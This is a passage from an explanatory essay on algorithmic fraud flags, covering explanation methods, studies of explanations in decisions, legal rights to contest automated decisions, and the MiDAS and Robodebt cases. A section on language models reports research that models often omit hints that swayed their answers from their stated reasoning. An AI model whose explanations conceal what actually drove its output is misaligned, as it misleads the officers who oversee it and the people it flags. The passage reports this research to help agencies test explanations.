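| Claims as a couple | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Claims as a single person | 0.31 | 0.83 |

This model is *inherently readable* because the table is the whole model, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. Anyone can see that the car matters a lot for single claimants and hardly at all for couples. Real readable models add up points or follow a short list of rules, and each fact that developers add makes them harder to read.

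For models too complicated to read, developers often use *feature attribution*, which divides a score among the facts that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. It starts from a reference case, here a couple with no outsider's car, who would score 0.21. Denise scored 0.62 more. SHAP adds her facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score.

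| Order | Rise from the car | Rise from the single claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car first | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Single claim first | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The two averages add up to 0.62, so SHAP accounts for the whole difference. Two facts can be arranged in only two orders, but twenty can be arranged in more than two quintillion, so the software uses shortcuts or a random sample of the orders.

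A *counterfactual* explanation describes a small change that would have avoided the flag. Software finds one by altering the file and rescoring it until the score drops below 0.80. Denise's would be "If nobody else had registered a car at your address, your score would have been 0.31 and we would not have flagged you." In record matching, it might be "If your address had matched the one on the tax register, we would not have flagged you."

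### Where these methods fail

SHAP ranks the single claim above the car, while the counterfactual identifies the car as the reason for the flag. Both are correct about the model, but they would lead Denise to different conclusions. If she saw only the SHAP values, she might think the agency suspected her mainly for living alone.

The SHAP values also depend on the reference case. If the software starts from a single claimant with no outsider's car, it attributes all 0.52 of the difference to the car and none to the single claim. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) reports that most of the models it tested were sensitive to this choice, and that fraud detection has no obvious reference point. The best choice depends on the reader's question. Denise wants to know why the agency picked her out from other single claimants, so the software should compare her with them.

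Another popular method, LIME, makes many random changes to a file and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Because the changes are random, the explanation can differ from one run to the next. An agency with several methods could also pick whichever explanation looks best, and nobody outside the agency would know.

Correlated facts cause a different problem. Suppose the model also uses an insurance database that copies its addresses from the vehicle register, and the model gives the two records equal weight. SHAP would then split the car's 0.28 into 0.14 for each record. One misunderstanding would look like two minor ones, and the single claim would seem by far the most important fact. To calculate these values, the software may also have to score impossible files, in which the register shows the car at Denise's address but the copied record doesn't.

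Counterfactuals can involve things that a person can't change, such as being ten years older, or things that were never wrong. "If you had claimed as a couple, we would not have flagged you" is true of this model, since the score would be 0.25, but Denise isn't part of a couple, so acting on it would mean making a false claim. The counterfactual about the car is also based on an accurate record, because her brother did register it at her address, and the mistake was to infer that the car's owner lived there.

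Denise therefore needs to see the inference as well as the fact: "The vehicle register shows a car in another person's name at your address, so we think a partner may live with you." She can then accept the fact and dispute the inference. Neither SHAP nor a counterfactual search produces the inference, because the model contains no concept of a partner, so someone who understands why the car matters has to write it.

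### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. But in many of them the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a test on fake hotel reviews in which people alone got 51% right, people with AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

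Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation got 88%. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easier to spot.

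Most of those participants were amateurs, but experts have trouble too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they got 73% of the diagnoses right. Some then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and a deliberately biased one, with or without heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

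| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. When clinicians used biased models, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps and by about two points more without them. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. A position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), quotes the 9.1-point fall as evidence against relying on explanations, but the figure is misleading by itself because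 accuracy fell further without them.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the most relevant experiment for fraud teams. Three professional analysts reviewed real online purchases that a model had found neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Each version of the display covered 500 purchases, about 15% of them fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. Two versions were placebos, which "explained" the model's score with facts picked at random or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp.

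| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught | Revenue lost to mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Purchase details only | 79 | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 67 | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 58 | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Score and random facts | 56 | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 62 | 29.9% | 9.7% |

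The score made the analysts faster, but the real explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and were no more helpful than the random facts. The analysts still felt surer with a real explanation. They were certain of between 27% and 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. The apparent fall in fraud caught isn't statistically significant, because 500 purchases contain only about 75 frauds. The more serious weaknesses are that the study had only three analysts and that they saw the displays in a fixed order, so they may have learned to ignore explanations along the way.

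*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier study of the same analysts, reported that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in its sample were fraudulent, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate and weighted mistakes by their cost to the shop. They also used larger samples, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit. Still, an agency whose targets are rare should be wary of explanations tested only where targets are common.

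*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. In the experiments that compared AI advice with and without explanations, which involved 7,706 people, adding explanations improved performance only slightly. No type of explanation was significantly better than the others, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits.

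An average can also leave out what happens when the AI is wrong, which matters most when targets are rare. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so the study can't show whether explanations help anyone catch a mistake.

Fluent explanations from language models don't necessarily help people recognize when a prediction is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted students' exam results or adults' incomes with advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. People followed its predictions more often when it added a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as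 much as on right ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

More accurate models may not write more helpful explanations either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's explanations help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Explanations from more accurate models tended to help less, mainly because the explanations for their wrong answers were more convincing. Most of the readers were language models. In a small test, 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference of four judgments out of 152.

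Zhu and colleagues improved the explanations by adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check, but rewording them didn't help. This fits the arithmetic of second checks, since explaining the same evidence more clearly doesn't raise the odds that a flag is correct.

Another hopeful result comes from *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI. The AI's explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each supported its verdict, and they did not make people rely more on wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a very similar experiment, in which one participant recalled that the explanations had sometimes exposed "errors in the AI's logic". An obvious weakness of this approach, which *Show me the evidence* also raises, is that a model could cherry-pick the evidence.

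### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model asked why it flagged a file as suspicious will give a fluent answer. Researchers check such answers by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and its stated reasoning should mention the hint.

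An AI model's explanation often doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are old models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

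How often researchers find that a model acknowledged a hint also depends on where they look. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the working. Either way, an officer who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

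These percentages are rough. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. Planted hints are also unusual in exam questions, but case files are full of natural ones. A colleague's remark that a claimant "seemed shifty" could sway a model, which might then write a plausible explanation about the car without mentioning the remark.

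*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that an agency could adapt. The test changes the detail that the model's explanation gives as decisive and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the agency deletes the car from Denise's file and the model still flags a possible partner, the car wasn't the decisive reason. To find reasons that the explanation left out, the agency should also change details that don't appear in it, such as her surname or the colleague's remark, and repeat this across many files.

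A language model's explanation is even less reliable if a different system produced the score. Unless the agency tells the language model what caused the score, it has no access to the cause and will give a plausible guess. The agency should give it the attribution or counterfactual from the scoring model and have it only restate that result in plain English.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

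In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, decided how much explanation a person can demand. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically scored her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to say more, claiming a trade secret.

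A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the firm should give the woman it had scored the data used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have had to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

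The EU judges, by contrast, ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, be easy to understand and show which of their personal data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the decision. The firm can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complicated. If its real assessment differed from the one it had sent the customer, it also had to explain the difference.

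The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual and has the same weakness. A firm could comply by naming her age, which she can't change, and leaving out an outdated address that she could have corrected. The judges insisted that she must be able to contest the decision, which is a good argument against such a choice, but they didn't say which counterfactual a firm must give.

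The court held that if a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see, but it should not withhold everything. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the judges held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

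The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The same court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. This weakens the argument an agency could make that an officer decided Denise's case. Police work falls under separate rules, and the GDPR also lets member states restrict the right by law for aims such as preventing crime. Agencies that look for fraud are likely to rely on those restrictions.

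### Would explanations help fraudsters?

Fraud teams object that anyone who learns why the system flagged them will know what to hide next time. The objection has some merit, because a claimant with a real undeclared partner could read Denise's explanation and have him register his car at his mother's house. But reasons vary in how easily a fraudster can exploit them and in how much an honest person needs them.

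| Reason for the flag | Can a fraudster easily avoid it? | Does an honest person need it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employer reports wages that the claim leaves out | No, short of giving up the job or being paid in cash | Yes, the record may be wrong or about someone else |
| An outsider's car is registered at the address | Yes, by registering it elsewhere | Yes, there may be an innocent reason |
| The claimant is under 25 | No | Yes, to challenge discrimination |
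| The claimant filled in the form at 3 a.m. | Yes, by waiting until morning | Yes, if it led to the flag, though there is no error to correct |
| The amount is just above a limit for checks | Yes, by claiming slightly less | Seldom, unless the amount is wrong |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the last two reasons. Those two reasons are also poor grounds for stopping a payment, because many honest people fill in forms at night or claim more than the limit. The reasons that best support harsh action tend to be facts about the claimant's life that someone else has recorded, which are harder to fake.

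Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because an organised gang can submit many claims and see which ones get through. Denise has only one claim, so she cannot experiment. Explanations would still make the gang's task easier, particularly if it could collect hundreds and piece together the rule.

The system in the earlier example flags 900 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. Suppose that without explanations the agency would suspend all of them. At the invented costs used earlier, this would save £500 per fraudster and do £250 of harm to each honest claimant. If explanations taught a tenth of the fraudsters to escape, the agency would lose £45,000. Explanations would make up for that if they let 180 of the honest people (under 2%) clear up the mistake before losing their money. If half of the fraudsters escaped, 900 honest people (9%) would have to do so. These sums leave out the cost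 of any new fraudsters who might be attracted, which Amarasinghe and colleagues include when they estimate what missed fraud costs a shop.

Partial disclosure reduces the risk. Denise needs to know about the car and the suspected partner, but not the threshold, the weight of each fact or what else the system checks. The agency can also change the facts it uses, or add random checks so that nobody can be sure of avoiding one. But it should state the disputed fact clearly, because a message like "We found a discrepancy in your records" keeps the rule secret without giving an honest person anything specific to answer.

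Independent review can cover what the agency withholds. A regulator or court could examine the full model, test whether its explanations match how it works, and check the secret parts for discrimination or plain mistakes. The EU court set out a similar arrangement for trade secrets, although that case wasn't about fraudsters gaming a system. Review can't entirely replace an explanation, because the reviewer doesn't know facts the flagged person could supply, such as that Denise's brother is between flats. If an agency can't reveal even the central fact behind a flag, for instance because it would expose an informant, then before stopping a payment it should find other evidence that it can disclose.

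## Giving the flagged person a way to contest

An explanation is useful only if someone with the authority to act hears the flagged person's answer, as happened with Denise. In the example of a million people, the same process would have to work for 9,990 innocent people, and it can fail at any step.

### From notice to compensation

The person first needs *notice*, a message that reaches them before any consequence and tells them what the agency suspects, what it plans to do and how long they have to reply. Agencies usually write to the last address on file, but many flags concern old claims by people who have since moved. The person also needs the data and reasons behind the flag. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out which evidence was missing from their applications, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026),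 a law review article on welfare fraud algorithms.

Flagged people also need a channel they can use. A website with no phone number shuts out people who lack a computer or don't understand the questions. HMRC stopped families' payments before writing to them, and sent some of them 73 questions. Whoever reads the answers must look at the evidence afresh and be able to overturn the flag. In India, software wrongly recorded slum dwellers as car owners, so they lost their subsidised food. Officials often went by the software's records even after people had proved they were entitled, according to reporting that Gilman cites.

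Both the person and the agency should have deadlines. Agencies often give the person 30 days from the date on the letter but set no limit for themselves. It would be fairer to count the person's time from when they learn of the flag, and to drop the flag if the agency misses its deadline. The agency should normally hold off on any consequence until it decides, because winning after six months does little for a tenant who was evicted after three. Michigan agreed to pay $55 million to settle a lawsuit by people who had to repay benefits before the state had resolved their appeals.

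A successful appeal should also lead to corrections in every system that copied the flag. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. The mistake spread to other government databases. In 2014, after eight years of litigation, a federal judge ordered the government to find and correct every copy. The last step is compensation. The agency knows how much money it took from each person and can return it without requiring an application, but it will need to ask about late fees, evictions and other losses.

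Suppose each of these eight steps works for 90% of people: notice, reasons, channel, reviewer, time limit, a pause in the consequence, correction, and compensation. If failures are independent, only 43% get through all eight (0.9^8). The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because people who struggle with one step tend to struggle with the next.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish fraud. Gilman reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. Over the next 22 months the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud.

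MiDAS was a record-matching system. A judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper. If the claimant didn't answer, the agency found that they had lied deliberately. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had written that any mistake was unintentional.

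The questionnaire didn't warn people that silence would count as fraud, and it gave no facts about the suspicion. The consultancy CSG had advised the agency to make clear that the form was about fraud and to show how much money was at stake, but the agency did neither. The same court later held in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the forms were not enough to tell people they were accused of fraud.

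The evidence was often poor too. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter and nothing in the other seven would appear to have earned $300 every week. If they had claimed benefits for those seven weeks and truthfully reported no income, they would look like a fraudster. MiDAS also had no way to distinguish a deliberate false statement, which is fraud, from a mistake.

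After a finding, the claimant received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither explained why it thought the claimant had lied. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't mention that they could appeal late if they had a good reason. After that, the agency demanded the overpayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, higher for larger sums. It took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

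Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Ten months later, an examiner opened a fraud case because her former employer said she had quit voluntarily, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer. In May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and notices went to an address she had left, and the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The state later reviewed her case, but its letter with the result came back as undeliverable.

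Cahoo admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and not read its letters. Mendyk admitted that she was supposed to keep her address up to date and that she had reported her wages wrongly, though she said this was a mistake. She later signed a settlement admitting fraud. But a good system has to work for people who move house and ignore old emails, because many people do. It also has to distinguish a mistake from a lie, because in Mendyk's case the difference was more than $22,000 in penalties.

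Appeals should have exposed the problem, since the judges who heard them were scathing and one called the agency's evidence almost laughable. But according to a newspaper report that Gilman cites, agency managers complained to a senior official in the hearing system, who pressured the most critical judges. Meanwhile, legal aid offices were receiving hundreds of calls, and the agency also faced pressure from a lawsuit, press coverage and the federal Labor Department. In August 2015, after staff warned the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, the agency switched off automatic findings. The next month the Labor Department told the agency that an automated system could not make a fraud finding, and that every finding first required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules.

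### How many Michigan findings were wrong

The famous figure that 93% of the accusations were wrong comes from a 2016 review of 22,427 cases. The review found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The system had flagged 53,633 cases in all. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applied to cases that the computer had handled alone. By 2017, the state had finished a much larger review, described in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

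| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First review, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

If the final review includes the first one, about three quarters of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong. The best single figure for MiDAS is therefore 70%, not 93%, though it leaves out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed. The reviewers are also often misidentified. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) shows a federal appeals court crediting the 93% to the state's Auditor General, but the unemployment agency did the review itself, with the Labor Department. The auditor's figure was separate but similar-sounding, with only 8% of appeals upholding the fraud finding, according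 to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

A person whose fraud finding is reversed may still not have been owed the money. The state said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Halfway through the review of the investigator cases, 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't, so some of those people may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. Another 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new, which they could have learned by phoning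 at the start.

Michigan changed its law in 2017 to forbid fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer. It also refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, though in 2019 it was still looking for about 500 others, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). An agency that keeps the penalties it collects has little reason to look for its own mistakes. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just used $10 million of it to balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

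A class action brought in 2015 ended in a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The lawyers said everyone who claimed would get back more than the state had seized from them. But the state's supreme court had limited the case to people whose first seizure came on or after 9 March 2015, which shut out many of the earliest victims. Of the 8,205 people who qualified, 3,206 filed a claim, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

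### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, its welfare department took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or be charged a debt, which the government took from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) uses the official inquiry's count of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

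The Robodebt letters gave no phone number and didn't identify the period of the supposed overpayment. They sent people to a website that displayed a long legal text above a button marked "Next". Many people clicked it to find out how to object, but under the small print below, the click counted as an admission, Moynihan recounts in *Robodebt*. Those who managed to object often had to find payslips and bank statements several years old, although the department had the legal power to obtain such records itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

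The appeal tribunal, like the judges in Michigan, usually found the evidence inadequate. It wasn't satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate in 431 cases, and it accepted the averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department didn't appeal against the rulings it lost or change the scheme. It cancelled the debts of the people who had won and kept sending letters to everyone else. An appeal could have led to a published ruling from a higher tier that other people could use. Carney, who ruled against the department as a tribunal member in 2017, calls this gaming the review process. He is not an entirely neutral witness, but the inquiry reached much the same conclusion.

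Lawyers at a separate ministry, the Department of Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be legal. Frontline staff, welfare groups and an online campaign called #NotMyDebt also objected, and parliamentary inquiries and the ombudsman looked into the scheme without stopping it. A court case finally ended it in November 2019, when the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Carney warns that, under the rules of that time, a future scheme with bad arithmetic but a sound legal basis might have survived until a change of government.

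The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. A public inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside its approval of that settlement and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share, so they will receive an average of roughly A$3,500 each after the litigation funder takes A$35 million. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of larger losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the others are due to start in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

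### Who should have to prove it

Both schemes treated silence as proof, which is a bad rule when the base rate is low. Suppose the agency in the example of a million people writes to all 10,890 people it has flagged and suspends everyone who doesn't reply. Suppose 80% of the fraudsters stay silent, but so do 40% of the honest people, because letters get lost or they can't complete the form. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 2. The agency would suspend 720 fraudsters and 3,996 honest people, so the PPV among those suspended would be only 15%.

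These response rates are invented, but the Michigan figures support the argument. Nobody had appealed in the 62,784 cases reviewed, yet about 70% of the fraud findings were wrong.

If most flags are wrong, the agency should have to prove its case. With the invented figures used earlier, suspending a payment instead of making a phone call is justified only if the flag has at least a 70% probability of being right. To get there from a PPV of 8.3%, the agency needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 26. The agency can also usually get that evidence more easily than the claimant can. It can demand records from an employer, whereas Denise can't easily prove that nobody lives with her.

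An agency with a limited budget would do better to investigate only the strongest flags, and accept that it will miss some fraud, than to make claimants clear their own names. There is a reasonable case for asking claimants to do this, because investigations cost money and claimants know some facts, such as cash earnings, better than the agency does. In the example, 900 of the 10,890 people flagged are fraudsters and catching each one saves £500, so investigating every flag would lose money if an investigation cost more than about £41. But asking claimants to clear their names would shift the work and expense to 9,990 honest people, who are worse at finding the evidence and have less money.

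Urgency is a better argument, particularly when fraud is common. Gilman notes that during the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to file unemployment claims in bulk, and the US government's auditors estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. If a tenth of all claims are fraudulent, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 is right ten times in eleven. Money sent to a gang is rarely recovered, so it is sensible to hold a first payment for two days while someone checks an identity document. This still makes the agency prove its case, because at that base rate the flag is most of the proof. The danger is that the agency keeps the emergency rule after the gangs have gone and the PPV has fallen back to 8%.

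Claimants can still have a duty to help. The agency can fairly ask Denise one specific question, such as whose car is outside, and take her answer into account. If she doesn't answer, the agency should look for other evidence and keep paying her if it finds none.

### Flags that must stay secret for a time

Immediate notice can ruin an investigation, because a suspect may destroy evidence or warn others. That justifies a delay, but seldom permanent secrecy. US wiretapping law is a useful model. The government normally has to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of the surveillance ending, unless a judge agrees to postpone the notice. An agency could similarly set a date when a flag stops being secret, and let only an independent reviewer extend it. It should also avoid taking away money or liberty while the person can't respond, unless the danger is serious.

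If some evidence has to stay secret, someone else can test it. In certain British security cases, a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person. After seeing it, the advocate can't normally discuss the case with that person, and so may never learn of an innocent explanation, such as that a suspicious trip was for a cousin's wedding. British and European judges have held that, at least where someone's liberty is at stake, the person must know enough of the allegations to answer them.

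The redress system for American terrorism watchlists can help some travellers while disclosing little. A traveller who has trouble at an airport can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, DHS TRIP, with copies of identity documents. Many applicants only share a name with somebody on a list. They can get a redress number to enter when they book, which helps the software tell the two people apart.

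People who really are on a list have a much harder time. Most get a reply that neither confirms nor denies that they are listed. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that this was unconstitutional for Americans barred from flying, so in 2015 the government changed the procedure for the No Fly List. A US citizen or permanent resident whom an airline has refused to board can now learn whether they are on the list and ask why. The government sends an unclassified summary of its reasons if it thinks it can, but sometimes it gives none. The person can reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review.

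Listed people get no hearing before a neutral judge at the first stage and have no right to question witnesses, and the ban stays in place throughout. The government needs only a reasonable suspicion that the person is a threat, which is far below "more likely than not". Denise could show that her brother lived elsewhere, but a listed person has no document to prove that they won't commit an attack next year. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the revised process in 2019. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave listed people some help when it ruled for Yonas Fikre, an American whom the government had taken off the list while he was suing. The Court held that the government couldn't end his case merely by promising not to put him back on the list based on what it then knew.

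### What the law gives a flagged person

The most general protection is Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, a person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is likely for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article doesn't specify them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, mainly to clarify when companies may rely on the contract exception.

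Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers serious decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, but it gives no right of appeal. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the test for which systems are high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so anyone invoking it now could expect a dispute about whether it has any effect yet.

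Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make serious decisions by machine alone in most circumstances, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The police can set these safeguards aside to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. Benefits law also leaves a gap, because claimants can appeal to a tribunal if the DWP ends their Universal Credit but not if it only suspends the payments.

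The United States has no general right to contest an automated decision, but it has older rules on benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing, and told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the cost of extra safeguards. A flag's PPV directly measures that risk, so a low PPV is a strong argument for holding a hearing before acting on the flag.

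Federal rules also vary by programme. States must offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. People who receive food stamps have 90 days to ask for a hearing, and they generally keep their benefits in the meantime if they ask within the notice period, which is at least ten days. To disqualify someone at a hearing for deliberate cheating, the state needs "clear and convincing" evidence. A White House memo of April 2025 directs federal agencies to offer human review and an appeal, where appropriate, to people whom high-impact AI has harmed, but it doesn't bind the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food stamps.

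Many of these protections weaken or no longer apply if a flag only "supports" a human decision. The EU court's *SCHUFA* ruling, under which a score can count as a decision, partly closes this gap. Under the British act, the test is whether a person's involvement was "meaningful", which leaves room for argument. A signature is a poor test of that. In Michigan, staff applied the same decision rules as the computer, and 44% of the findings in cases referred to an investigator were wrong. A better test is whether the officer had evidence beyond the flag, had time to read it, and sometimes disagreed with the flag.

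The law usually doesn't treat selecting someone for investigation as a decision. If an agency investigates a claimant every year because of the same faulty record and clears them each time, the claimant may have nothing to appeal. Agencies could solve this by letting people dispute the record behind a flag as well as the outcome of the investigation.

### Designing a system that people can contest

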